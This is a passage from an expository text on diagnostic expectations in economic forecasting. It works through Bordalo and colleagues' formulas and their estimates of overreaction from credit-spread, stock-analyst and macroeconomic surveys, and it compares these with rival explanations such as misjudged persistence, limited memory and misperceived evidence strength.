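The forecaster's mood depends more on how the index reached its current level than on the level itself. Bordalo and colleagues note that improving news leads to too much optimism and worsening news to too much pessimism, even if the economy ends up in the same place. Suppose the index is now at 0.8. The rational forecast for next year is 0.64 whatever happened before. If the index was at 0 last year, the diagnostic forecast is 1.22. If it was at 2, a rational forecaster last year would have expected 1.28 for next year. The rational forecast has therefore fallen by 0.64, and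 the diagnostic forecast is 0.64 − 0.91 × 0.64, or 0.06. In this second case the economy is still well above its average, but the forecaster expects it to fall almost all the way back to average by next year.

The size of the mistake also depends on how well today's news actually predicts the future. With a persistence of 0.2, the same shock of 1 would produce a rational forecast of 0.20 and a diagnostic forecast of 0.38. With a persistence of 0, this year's value would not help predict next year's, and both forecasts would be 0. Someone who extrapolates mechanically, for example by adding half of the latest change to the current value, would forecast 1.5 in all these cases.

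Economists can test this prediction by checking whether people extrapolate more when they forecast more persistent quantities. It also protects the model from Robert Lucas's objection to mechanical forecasting rules, that people change how they form expectations when policy changes. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of a government that commits to higher inflation. A rule based only on past inflation would not respond until prices rose, whereas a diagnostic forecaster raises his forecast immediately, because the rational forecast has risen, and raises it too far.

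His forecast for two years ahead, 1.22, is 80% of his forecast for one year ahead, 1.53, so he judges the persistence correctly. His error is in the starting point. A rival explanation of overreaction is that people misjudge the persistence. Guo notes the same pattern in a small model of a whole economy, where diagnostic expectations change the initial impact of shocks but not the rate at which their effects carry over.

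### Neglecting one tail and inflating the other

Because the believed curve keeps its shape, the forecaster is not overconfident about the accuracy of his forecast. But moving the curve even a moderate distance can greatly change the probabilities at its two ends, or tails. Bordalo and colleagues give an example in which the rational forecast is 0 and a disaster is any value more than two standard deviations below 0. The true chance of disaster is 2.275%, or about one in 44. If diagnostic expectations raise the forecast by one standard deviation, the threshold for disaster is three standard deviations below the forecast, and the forecaster thinks the chance of disaster is 0.135%, or about one in 740.

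The true chance of a value more than two standard deviations *above* 0 is also 2.275%, but he believes it is about 16%. An earlier model by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Robert Vishny assumed that investors neglect unlikely events in general. Under diagnostic expectations, people instead neglect unlikely disasters and exaggerate unlikely successes after good news, and do the opposite after bad news.

The shift in the running example is smaller, at 0.73 of a standard deviation. The true chance that the outcome falls more than two standard deviations below the rational forecast is 2.3%, and the chance that it falls more than two above is the same. The forecaster puts these chances at 0.3% and 10%.

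This neglect of risk is worst in a calm economy, where a mild exaggeration of good news is enough to make people ignore most of the danger. Suppose the shocks normally have a standard deviation σ of only 0.5, but this year's shock is still 1. The diagnostic forecast is still 1.53, since σ doesn't appear in the formula. But the error of 0.73 is now almost one and a half standard deviations, and the perceived chance of landing at least two standard deviations below the rational forecast falls to 0.03%, compared with 0.9% if σ were 2.

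People who give the same best guess can disagree widely about the risk of disaster. A survey that asks only for a best guess will miss this disagreement. The disagreement also lets researchers test more than the formula, because the distorted density makes a prediction about each tail that Muth's linear equation alone does not.

### Forecasts of a yes-or-no event

Many forecasts are about whether something will happen, such as a recession next year, rather than about an amount. The normal curve doesn't apply to these, but the distorted density does. Let p be the correct probability after the news and q the correct probability before it. The believed chances of the two outcomes are then proportional to:

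yes: p × (p ÷ q)^θ

no: (1 − p) × ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))^θ

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds the forecaster believes. The rescaling factor is the same in both lines, so it cancels:

believed odds = odds now × (odds now ÷ odds before the news)^θ

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

believed log-odds = log-odds now + θ × (log-odds now − log-odds before the news)

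This formula has the same form as the one for amounts, with log-odds in place of forecasts. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the news divided by the odds before it equal the likelihood ratio of the news. We can therefore get the believed odds by raising the likelihood ratio to the power 1 + θ and multiplying the result by the old odds. With a θ of 1 the power is 2, which is why the doctor in the previous section in effect counted one positive test twice.

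Suppose news correctly raises the chance of a recession from 10% to 20%. The odds go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A forecaster with a θ of 0.91 believes the odds are 0.25 × 2.25^0.91, or 0.52, which is a probability of 34%. If no more news arrives by the next forecast, he goes back to 20%.

Evidence of the same strength should raise a chance of 80% to 90%, but he would raise it to 95%. He overshoots by the same amount in log-odds in both cases, but by 14 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second. Applying the formula directly to probabilities would not work, because news that should raise a chance from 60% to 95% would lead to a belief of 127%.

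*The social value of overreaction to information* also allows θ to be negative, in which case the formula describes underreaction. With a θ of −0.5, the forecaster would raise the estimated chance of a recession from 10% to only 14%. Bordalo and colleagues rule out negative values, because giving extra weight to representative outcomes can only exaggerate the news. A measured θ below 0 would fit the equation but contradict their explanation of it.

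The order of the evidence also affects the forecast. Take the two bags of poker chips from the first section. Someone with a θ of 0.91 sees a red chip and puts the chance of the mostly red bag at 93%, instead of the correct 80%. The experimenter returns the chip and draws a blue one. The two draws cancel out, so the correct answer under Bayes' rule is 50% in either order. But he says 22%, because he compares 50% with the 80% that was correct before the blue chip. If the blue chip had come first, he would have said 78%.

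A 1978 experiment that Bordalo and colleagues describe provides a rough check on this version. Ward Casscells and colleagues asked physicians how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 2% if the test catches every case. The physicians' average answer was 56%, and the most common was 95%.

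The formula correctly predicts the direction of the error, but a θ of 0.91 would produce an answer of only 23%. Reaching 56% would require a θ of about 1.4, and reaching 95% would require about 2.3. The 56% average may not describe any actual physician, since a mix of 2% and 95% answers could also produce it. A physician could also arrive at 95% by ignoring how rare the disease is, or by subtracting the 5% error rate from 100%. So although the answers are strong evidence that physicians misread the test, they only weakly support the explanation that physicians compared the patient with an untested one.

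The errors average zero in forecasts of amounts, but generally not in forecasts of yes-or-no events, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. The same doctor put the chance of sickness at 94% after a positive test and at about 0.06% after a negative one. Across the 2,000 people, his probabilities add up to about 176 cases, when there are only 100. He overreacts to both kinds of result, but a positive result can raise a small probability by much more than a negative one can lower it. So a forecaster who overreacts to news about rare events can look biased towards expecting them, even if he is only exaggerating the news.

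## Evidence from credit spreads, stock analysts and economic forecasters

The formula needs a value for θ, which should be about zero if forecasters outside the laboratory don't overreact. The economists who developed the model have estimated θ from professional forecasts of companies' borrowing costs, companies' profits and the wider economy. Their main estimates run from about 0.4 to 0.9, which would mean that forecasters respond to news 40% to 90% more strongly than they should. The evidence that forecasters overreact is considerably stronger than the evidence for any particular value of θ.

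### Forecasts of credit spreads

Companies pay more to borrow than the US government does because they are more likely to default. Bordalo and colleagues measured this difference, called the credit spread, as the yield on corporate bonds rated Baa, the lowest investment-grade rating, minus the yield on 10-year government bonds. The more worried lenders are, the wider the spread.

The forecasts came from Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 40 major financial institutions. Bordalo and colleagues took the consensus forecast for 64 quarters, from 1999 to 2014, and compared the past year's average spread with the average forecast for the next year. For every extra percentage point in the past year's spread, the next year's spread was 0.39 points higher on average, but the forecast was 0.65 points higher. The forecast error (actual minus forecast) therefore fell by 0.26 points.

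The equations imply that forecasters underestimated spreads after a calm year and overestimated them after a bad one. When the spread had averaged 2%, they expected 2.16% for the next year, and the average outcome was 2.41%. When it had averaged 4%, they expected 3.46%, and the average outcome was 3.19%. Their later revisions were also predictable. For each extra percentage point of spread today, they lowered their forecast for a given quarter by an average of 0.36 points over the next three quarters.

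The estimates are imprecise. The 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.23, so alone, it doesn't rule out a true figure of 0.65. (The paper's tables label the bracketed figures as standard errors, but some are negative, so they must be t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors.) The error coefficient of −0.26 is more reliable because it is 2.2 standard errors from zero. But each observation averages four quarters, so the 64 quarters contain only 16 separate years, and one financial crisis accounts for much of the movement. Bordalo and colleagues say they don't have enough data for a stringent test.

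To get from −0.26 to a value of θ, they needed a model of the spread itself. In their model, lenders' overreaction makes the spread itself overshoot and reverse. Forecasters don't foresee these reversals, which make the actual spread appear less persistent than economic conditions are. The persistence b in the formula is therefore the one implied by their forecasts, 0.65. The model then implies:

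error coefficient = −θ(1 + θ)b ÷ [(1 + θ)² + b² ÷ (1 − b²)]

With b = 0.65, a θ of 0.91 gives an error coefficient of −0.26. Bordalo and colleagues call this a "back of the envelope" calculation, and θ is sensitive to small changes in that coefficient. With b still at 0.65, θ falls to about 0.4 if the coefficient is one standard error weaker and rises to about 1.8 if it is one standard error stronger.

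Bordalo and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation for the same numbers, which is that analysts may think credit conditions last longer than they do. These regressions can't distinguish that mistake from diagnostic expectations.

### Stock analysts' forecasts of company growth

Stock analysts provide a much larger record. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) used analysts' forecasts of each US company's growth in earnings per share over the next three to five years. For each December from 1981 to 2015, they sorted companies by average forecast into ten groups of about 236. Analysts expected earnings to grow by 4% a year in the bottom group and 38% in the top one.

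Over the next year, the stocks that analysts were most pessimistic about returned 15% on average and the ones they were most optimistic about returned 3%. Rafael La Porta, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had found the same pattern in 1996, and the 2019 paper confirmed it with 20 more years of data.

The optimism seems to have come from past earnings growth. In the three years before the sorting, average earnings per share rose by 56% in the top group and fell by 8% in the bottom group. Afterwards, growth slowed in the top group and analysts lowered their forecasts for it, while earnings in the bottom group recovered and analysts raised their forecasts. Some of this would happen even with rational analysts, since very fast growth rarely lasts, but rational analysts would have allowed for the slowdown and these analysts did not. Among top-group companies with positive earnings both at the start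 and five years later, growth averaged 11% a year, compared with an average forecast of 39%.

Analysts may also publish forecasts they don't believe, for example to please companies or to follow the market's enthusiasm. To check whether investors shared the analysts' optimism, Bordalo and colleagues looked at stock returns in the few days around earnings announcements. Companies in the top group had pleasantly surprised investors before the sorting and disappointed them afterwards. So investors seem to have made much the same mistake, whether or not the analysts believed their own forecasts.

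The low returns are harder to interpret, because stocks can have low returns for reasons other than disappointed hopes. Ordinary market risk doesn't explain them, since the top group's stocks were more sensitive to the market and did worse in downturns, which should have earned investors a higher return. But the gap in returns is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the companies' profitability. Bordalo and colleagues reply that such controls don't necessarily measure risk.

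A more direct test is whether forecast revisions predict forecast errors, a method Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced in 2015. A negative coefficient indicates overreaction. When the average growth forecast for a company had risen by 10 percentage points over three years, its growth over the following three to five years fell short of the new forecast by about 3 extra points. The effect was weaker for forecast changes over a single year, and over the shortest horizon it was indistinguishable from zero. For earnings only one or two years ahead, there was some evidence of underreaction.

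These changes are a cruder measure of news than strict revisions, which update a forecast of the same outcome. A growth forecast from 1990 and one from 1993 cover different years, so the difference between them reflects both news and the change in the years covered. The test of rationality still works, because analysts knew both numbers when they made the later forecast.

Bordalo and colleagues then simulated companies and analysts, and looked for the parameters that best reproduced the persistence of earnings and the size of this overreaction. The best θ was 0.90, so analysts reacted about twice as strongly as the news warranted. The simulation fit best when analysts judged news against what was known 11 quarters earlier, rather than one quarter earlier. The reported spread of 0.07 around θ measures how much the estimate varied across 30 runs of the simulation, not how much it might change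 with a different sample of companies.

The model had six parameters to match six target numbers, so a good match proves little. The returns are a better check because the estimation didn't use them. The simulated market returned 14.0% on the least favoured stocks and 5.4% on the most favoured, a gap of 8.6 points compared with about 12 in the data. The model did less well on the forecasts. It predicted that analysts would expect growth of 22.5% in the top group, but they expected 39%. It also predicted that they would be too pessimistic about the bottom group, but they were too optimistic about both groups. General optimism unrelated to news would explain both errors, and θ doesn't measure it.

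### Why individuals can overreact while the consensus underreacts

Forecasts of the whole economy seemed to contradict this evidence. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found that consensus forecasts of inflation and similar quantities move too little in response to news. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the same test to individual forecasters as well as the consensus. They used Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters answer anonymously every quarter. The two surveys provided 22 series of forecasts for outcomes about a year ahead. The oldest series starts in 1968, and all end in 2016.

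The consensus coefficient was positive, which indicates underreaction, in 17 of the 22 series, and it was statistically significant at the 5% level in 9 of those. The individual coefficient was negative in 14 series and significant in 8 of those. For nominal GDP, the size of the economy before adjusting for inflation, the coefficient was +0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals. When the consensus growth forecast rose by one percentage point, growth exceeded the new forecast by 0.56 points on average, but when an individual raised their forecast by a point, growth fell short of it by an average of 0.22 points.

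Both can be true of the same people if each sees only part of the news. For example, a country might have four regions, each of which is equally likely to add 2 points to next year's national growth or subtract 2, independently of the others. Four forecasters each learn the result for only one region. Before the news, they all forecast zero.

The northern forecaster learns that the north will add 2 points. The other regions average zero, so the rational forecast is +2, but with a θ of 0.5 she forecasts +3. Over many years in which the north does this well, growth averages +2, so her forecasts are 1 point too high on average. The other three forecasters overreact too.

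The consensus is the average of all four forecasts:

| Regions with good news | Actual growth | Consensus forecast | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +8 | +3.0 | +5.0 |
| 3 | +4 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 0 | −8 | −3.0 | −5.0 |

In a year when every region does well, each forecaster predicts growth of +3 and actual growth is +8. Each overreacts to her own quarter of the news and misses the other three. The regression coefficient is −0.33 for individuals and +1.67 for the consensus. If θ were 0, individuals would be rational and their coefficient would be 0, but the consensus coefficient would be +3. A sluggish consensus is therefore not evidence that any forecaster is sluggish. In this example, individual overreaction makes the consensus more accurate.

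If all four forecasters instead saw the news from every region, each forecaster and the consensus would predict 1.5 times the true growth, and both coefficients would be −0.33. The model of Bordalo and colleagues uses noisy private signals instead of regions, but it also implies that the more news forecasters have in common, the more the consensus should behave like an individual forecaster. Their data fit this fairly well. Everyone who forecasts long-term interest rates can see the same bond prices, and the consensus coefficient for forecasts of 10-year government bond yields was close to zero.

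Noise in the answers could produce a similar pattern. If a forecaster accidentally writes 3.5 instead of 3.0, his revision is half a point too high and his error is half a point too low, so the individual coefficient becomes more negative. Across 40 people such slips mostly cancel, so they barely affect the consensus. To address this, Bordalo and colleagues used the revision for one quarter to predict the error for a different quarter, and individuals still appeared to overreact. This accounts for isolated slips, but not for a baseless hunch that raises all of a forecaster's numbers at once.

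Incentives seem a less likely cause of the overreaction. A forecaster who wants attention might exaggerate, but forecasters also overreact in the anonymous survey, where they can't build a reputation. A forecaster who wants to stay close to other forecasters would underreact.

### Three estimates of θ from the same forecasts

Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ for these series in three ways. The first estimates θ together with the amount of noise in forecasters' information, choosing the values that best reproduce the size of their errors and revisions. It doesn't use the regression coefficients, and it gives an average θ of 0.59. The second calculates the θ that would produce each individual coefficient, and the paper reports an average of 0.42. The third requires every series to have the same θ, and the best value is 0.5. On this basis they conclude that forecasters react to economic news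 about 50% too strongly.

The averages agree better than the estimates behind them:

| Series | Consensus coefficient | Individual coefficient | θ from size of errors and revisions | θ from individual coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Housing starts | 0.40 | −0.23 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Baa corporate bond yield | −0.18 | −0.29 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
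| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.28 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 | 0.90 | 5.46 |

Individual forecasters underreacted when predicting unemployment and short-term interest rates, so a θ that fits their coefficients has to be negative. The method based on the size of errors and revisions gives a positive θ for these series, but it could not have given a negative one because Bordalo and colleagues searched only values of zero and above. The two methods disagree about the sign of θ in eight of the 22 series.

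The average of 0.42 also depends heavily on federal government consumption, which has an estimated θ of 5.46 and a confidence interval from −3.38 to 27.85. The interval is so wide because the coefficient of −0.59 is close to the most extreme value the model can produce, where a small change in the coefficient changes θ by a large amount. The other 21 estimates average about 0.15. The typical forecaster in these surveys may therefore overreact by much less than 50%, depending on which method one trusts.

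The agreement with the earlier value of 0.9 is also less reassuring than it looks. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer co-wrote all three papers, and the credit and macroeconomic studies both use Blue Chip forecasts of Baa bond yields for some of the same years. The credit estimate is so imprecise that it would have been consistent with almost any moderate overreaction.

### Evidence for the explanation

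Evidence that representativeness causes the overreaction has to come from predictions that other explanations don't share. The most distinctive prediction of diagnostic expectations is that analysts will exaggerate a fast-growing company's chance of becoming the next Google, because fast growth raises that chance by a large proportion, even though it remains small.

To test this, Bordalo and colleagues first checked whether there was a real difference to exaggerate, by comparing the later growth of companies in the top group with that of all other companies. Average growth was only a little higher in the top group, at 11% a year compared with 8%, but the group contained a larger share of exceptional companies. The growth rates that most distinguished it were above 40% a year. They then compared the range of forecasts for the top group with the range of outcomes, and found that analysts predicted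 exceptional growth for far more companies than achieved it.

The kernel of truth implies this pattern. The result for the bottom group also fits. That group's most distinctive growth rate was about zero rather than sharply negative, which may be why analysts weren't too gloomy about it.

But analysts gave a single number for each company, not a set of probabilities, so their forecasts can't show whether they inflate the upper tail in particular. A forecast of 40% could come from an analyst who is confident of 40%, or from one who sees a one-in-four chance of 100% and otherwise expects 20%. Only the second analyst has a future Google in mind. If analysts had just added 28 points to every company's growth, they would also have predicted too many exceptional companies. The comparison also leaves out nearly a third of the top group, because those companies were losing money when analysts made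 their forecasts and percentage growth from a negative number has no meaning. A direct test would ask analysts for the probability of exceptional growth.

The model also predicts that people's errors depend on the process they are forecasting. In the macroeconomic surveys, Bordalo and colleagues found that the individual coefficients were less negative for more persistent series, as the model implies, with a correlation of 0.49 (p = .02). With the same θ for every series, the model accounts for about a third of the differences between the individual coefficients. In the stock data, the gap in returns between the least and most favoured companies was 7.2 points where earnings growth was least persistent and 11.5 points where it was most persistent. These two findings are compatible because persistence makes news more important for the future, so the mistake is larger in absolute terms but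 a smaller fraction of how much forecasts move overall.

Some economic series keep moving in the same direction for a few quarters and then partly reverse. Forecasters exaggerated both the initial momentum and the later reversal. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed for this pattern, they found overreaction even in unemployment and short-term interest rates, which had looked like exceptions. This reconciles the theory with the results that had fit it worst, but it also makes the conclusion that people overreact to unemployment news depend on which process the economist assumes unemployment follows.

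Stock analysts also lowered their long-term forecasts for the top group by an average of 2.6 points around the next annual earnings announcement, even when earnings beat expectations. A mechanical rule that adjusts a forecast only by the latest surprise would have raised the forecasts after good surprises. But rational analysts would also have lowered them, because they would expect fast growth to slow. The downgrades are therefore evidence against the mechanical rule, but they don't show overreaction.

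These tests make it hard to believe that forecasters follow a fixed rule and ignore how the economy works. They are much weaker evidence that representative outcomes come to mind too easily, because John Muth's formula makes the same predictions about persistence without any psychology. Also, none of the three field studies changes the comparison group the way the experiment with coloured T-shirts did.

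### Findings from 2026

*Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment that supports overreaction but doesn't settle the size of θ in the field. The experiment measured how strongly people react to evidence, where a strength of 1 is correct. In a task with urns, similar to the bags of poker chips, the average strength was 2.06 (confidence interval 1.73 to 2.48) among participants who fitted the standard pattern of updating. When the task involved a story, the average rose to 3.28. If this measure scales evidence in the same way as 1 + θ does, the urn result corresponds to a θ of about 1. But that result comes from a selected group of participants, and the difference between tasks suggests that θ may not be a fixed trait, so a value measured in one setting may not apply in another.

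*Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) follows Blue Chip consensus forecasts of economic output after unexpected news about the supply of oil. Because the news is an outside event, random noise in the forecasts can't look like overreaction, as it can in the earlier regressions. The consensus showed delayed overreaction, moving too little at first and too far later. Bordalo and colleagues suggested in 2020 that this could happen if news spreads slowly and each person overreacts on hearing it. The same forecasters could then seem to underreact or overreact, depending on how long after the news one measures their forecasts.

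## Rival explanations of the same forecasting errors

Representativeness is one possible reason forecasters overreact. They may also expect current conditions to last longer than those conditions do, give too much weight to the latest figure, or misjudge how informative a piece of evidence is. Any of these mistakes can produce the predictable errors that economists found in the surveys. To tell the explanations apart, we need situations in which they predict different forecasts.

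### Expecting current conditions to last

The simplest rival is that people misjudge persistence. They use the right kind of rule with the wrong number in it:

forecast = believed persistence × current value

Suppose the index of the economy's health, with its true persistence of 0.8, was at 1.25 last year and is at 1 this year, exactly as a rational forecaster expected. There is no news, so the diagnostic forecast for next year equals the rational one, 0.80. But someone who believes the persistence is 0.95 forecasts 0.95.

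If the index had jumped from 0 to 1 instead, this person would still forecast 0.95, because the formula uses only the current value. A diagnostic forecaster with a θ of 0.91 would forecast 1.53. A forecast further from the average than today's value is evidence against misjudged persistence, because someone making only that error would have to believe persistence was above 1 to give such a forecast.

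In a long record, the two mistakes also make different things predict the errors:

misjudged persistence: average error = (true persistence − believed persistence) × current value

diagnostic expectations: average error = −θ × true persistence × latest shock

An economist who knows the process can put both the current value and the latest shock into one regression and see which matters. Bordalo and colleagues' regressions on credit spreads used only the past level of the spread, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

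The errors also fade at different speeds. After the index jumps from 0 to 1, the person who misjudges persistence forecasts a value of 0.90 two years after the shock, while the rational forecast is 0.64. If no more news arrives, the index falls to 0.8 the next year and he lowers that forecast to 0.76, which is still too high. In that same year, the diagnostic forecaster lowers his forecast for the same date from 1.22 to the rational 0.64.

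Finally, the percentage error from misjudged persistence grows as people forecast further ahead. The forecast of 0.95 for next year is 19% too high, but the same person's forecast for five years ahead is 0.77, more than double the rational 0.33. The diagnostic forecast is 91% too high at both distances. Forecasters seem to overreact more when they look further ahead. Stock analysts, for example, overreacted in their long-term growth forecasts but not clearly in their forecasts for the next year or two. This favours misjudged persistence over the basic diagnostic formula.

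*Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, the study of forecasts after news about oil supply, also compares forecasts of output and consumer prices. After news that raised the price of oil by 10%, US output fell slowly for almost three years before reaching its lowest point. Forecasters at first lowered their year-ahead forecast of output by 0.1%, but output turned out 0.3% lower. They began to overreact only after about three years. Consumer prices rose at once and then drifted back, and forecasters overreacted from the start when predicting them.

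Both patterns could arise if forecasters expect the effect of the oil news to stay at its current size. They would then underestimate the future slump in output while it is deepening and overestimate it once it starts to ease. The effect on prices is largest at the beginning, so they would overestimate its future size immediately. The paper constructs forecasts from this rule, and they reproduce the delayed overreaction for output and the immediate overreaction for prices. It also tries two models of underreaction, one in which people play down more distant effects and another in which only some people update their forecasts each quarter. Neither produces the later overreaction.

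The paper argues that diagnostic expectations has trouble explaining the same facts. On its own, the model produces only overreaction, so it can't explain why output forecasts start slowly. Adding private or noisy information can explain the slow start, but then the consensus forecast for prices should start slowly too.

This argument is weaker than it first appears because it applies equally to models that combine slow-spreading news with misjudged persistence, as the paper acknowledges. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) had proposed such a model in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* after finding that forecasts respond too little to economic shocks at first and overshoot later. The problem therefore comes from the slow spread of news rather than from representativeness. A defender of diagnostic expectations could also reply that news about prices spreads faster than news about output.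 Official US consumer price figures come out monthly, while output figures come out quarterly and statisticians later revise them. If all forecasters see the same price data, their consensus should overreact at once, as it does in the model of Bordalo and colleagues when people share their information.

Defenders of diagnostic expectations cite evidence that individual forecasters exaggerated the later reversals in some economic series. Someone who projected the current level forward would have missed those reversals.

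It is also unclear why professionals would misjudge the persistence of a series they have watched for decades. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* suggests that they can't tell temporary shocks from lasting ones as they happen. If households mistake a temporary fall in income for a lasting one, they cut their spending, which lowers other people's incomes and seems to confirm the mistake. This feedback may explain errors in forecasts of the whole economy, but people make a similar mistake in laboratory experiments, where their forecasts don't affect the outcome.

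### Leaning on the latest figure

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, ran a large experiment to find out how overreaction depends on persistence. Surveys are poorly suited to this question because economists don't know what the forecasters knew, what they wanted from their forecasts, or what process generated the outcomes. The researchers controlled all three.

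Each participant forecast a randomly assigned process with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The participant saw 40 past values and then made forecasts for 40 rounds. In each round a new value appeared, and the participant forecast the next two values. Some follow-up experiments also asked for forecasts five periods ahead.

The researchers then calculated the persistence that would justify each group's forecasts. When the true persistence was 1, the implied persistence was also close to 1. As the true persistence fell, the implied persistence fell more slowly. When the true persistence was 0, so that each value was no help in predicting the next, participants still forecast as if it were 0.4. If the latest value was 10 points above average, they expected the next one to be about 4 points above average, when they should have expected the average. MIT students who understood this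 kind of process showed the same pattern, so unfamiliarity with the process doesn't explain it.

The basic diagnostic formula can't produce this result, because it gives the correct forecast when the persistence is 0, whatever the value of θ. For other levels of persistence, we can work out what the formula implies. The diagnostic forecast adds θ × persistence × latest shock to the rational forecast, and in a long record the latest shock accounts for a share 1 − persistence² of the variation in the current value. Therefore:

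implied persistence = true persistence × (1 + θ × (1 − true persistence²))

The explanation that Afrouzi and colleagues propose is that people use too little of the past. To forecast a process that returns to its average, one has to estimate the average. The latest value is already in mind, but recalling or working through earlier values takes effort, so people stop too soon. Their estimate of the average ends up too close to the latest value. In the full model, people choose how much to recall by weighing the effort against the gain in accuracy. A simplified version gives the latest value a fixed weight w in the estimated average, and the true average the rest:

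implied persistence = true persistence + (1 − true persistence) × w

The table compares the two formulas, using a θ of 0.5 and a w of 0.4.

| True persistence | Implied by diagnostic expectations | Implied by limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The value of 0.4 for w comes from the experiment's result at zero persistence, so the match in the top row does not test the theory. The two columns differ in how the gap between implied and true persistence changes as true persistence rises. Under limited memory, the gap is largest at zero persistence and shrinks steadily, whereas under diagnostic expectations it is zero at both ends of the range and largest in the middle. In the experiment, participants overreacted most to the least persistent processes, as limited memory predicts.

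Misjudged persistence also fits poorly here if people hold one fixed belief about how long things last. Afrouzi and colleagues found that older extrapolation rules adjust too little to the true persistence, while diagnostic expectations adjusts too much. People clearly noticed that some processes were more persistent than others, but they underestimated the differences.

Limited memory also predicts stronger overreaction in more distant forecasts, because these depend more on the estimated average and less on today's value. With a true persistence of 0.8 and a current value of 1, the simplified formula gives 0.88 instead of 0.80 for the next period, and 0.60 instead of 0.33 for five periods ahead. Afrouzi and colleagues estimated their full model from the one-period forecasts alone, and it closely predicted the forecasts for two and five periods ahead. This is better evidence for the model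 than a good fit to the data used to estimate it. The published version, *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), reports the same effects of persistence and distance.

The experiment changes how we should read some of the field evidence. Professional forecasters seemed to overreact more to less persistent series, which Bordalo and colleagues counted in favour of their model, but limited memory predicts this too. Afrouzi and colleagues reproduced the relationship in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and also found it in analysts' forecasts of company sales, although the analysts underreacted for most companies. The regressions are also unreliable for the least persistent series, where the explanations differ most. A nearly rational forecaster hardly revises a forecast of such a series, so there are almost no revisions to estimate from. When the researchers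 simulated diagnostic forecasters, the estimates became very imprecise at low persistence.

Defenders of diagnostic expectations can say that participants didn't know the true process, and that the model allows people to distort a mistaken belief. If participants thought persistence was about 0.27 when it was 0, a θ of 0.5 would raise it to the observed 0.4. But this reply relies on the rival explanation for most of the error, and the experiment gives no independent reason to choose 0.27. Defenders could also reply that participants compared the latest value with something other than the rational forecast, but that reply depends on how people choose a comparison.

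The two theories are also more similar than they appear in the table, since in both the errors come from uneven recall. Under diagnostic expectations, people fail to recall outcomes that the news has made less likely, while under limited memory they fail to recall ordinary past values. An experimenter could distinguish the theories by telling participants the long-run average. This would remove the source of the error in the model of Afrouzi and colleagues, but a diagnostic forecaster already uses the right average and would overreact as before.

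### Misjudging the strength of evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suggest that people overreact to some news and underreact to other news because they judge the strength of evidence imprecisely. People treat both very weak and very strong evidence as closer to typical strength than it is, so they overreact to the weak evidence and underreact to the strong.

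In the experiment, a computer picked one of two decks of cards, Green or Purple, with equal chances. Each deck contained diamonds and spades, and participants knew how many of each. In the main task, the share of diamonds in one deck equaled the share of spades in the other. Participants saw one card from the chosen deck and gave the probability that it came from the Green deck. If diamonds made up 55% of the Green deck and 45% of the Purple deck, the correct answer after seeing a diamond was 55%. The experiment varied the strength of the evidence from the card across 16 levels, with the correct probability of the more likely deck ranging from about 50.5% to 95.3%. Of the 552 people who completed the experiment, 500 passed an attention check and were included in the analysis.

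Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but they had hardly tested weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues point to a 2019 survey by Daniel Benjamin whose appendix lists over 500 comparable experimental conditions. The evidence justified a probability of at least 60% in all of them. Augenblick and colleagues found clear overreaction when the evidence justified a probability below 60%, and participants treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. They found no clear error in either direction between 60% and two-thirds, and underreaction above two-thirds.

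Their formula measures strength by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Because the power is below 1, perceived strength rises more slowly than true strength. The two are equal when the correct answer is 64%, so people overreact to evidence weaker than that and underreact to stronger evidence. Under diagnostic expectations, people instead multiply the strength of all evidence by 1 + θ. The next table compares the fitted formula's answers with those of a diagnostic forecaster with a θ of 0.5.

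| Correct answer | Fitted formula | Diagnostic expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| 55% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| 64% | 64% | 70% |
| 80% | 76% | 89% |
| 95% | 88% | 99% |

The two columns are nearly the same for weak evidence and differ more as the evidence becomes stronger. A test that uses only weak evidence could therefore seem to confirm diagnostic expectations. The measured θ would also depend on the evidence used, and for strong evidence it would be negative, which the theory of representativeness doesn't allow.

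Several results support the idea that people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test overreacted less to weak evidence and underreacted less to strong evidence. Both errors also shrank over the 12 rounds of the main task. Caring too much about news would not obviously explain why the two errors shrink together. When participants could buy cards before guessing, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. At one of the higher strengths, 81% bought fewer than the three cards that would have paid best.

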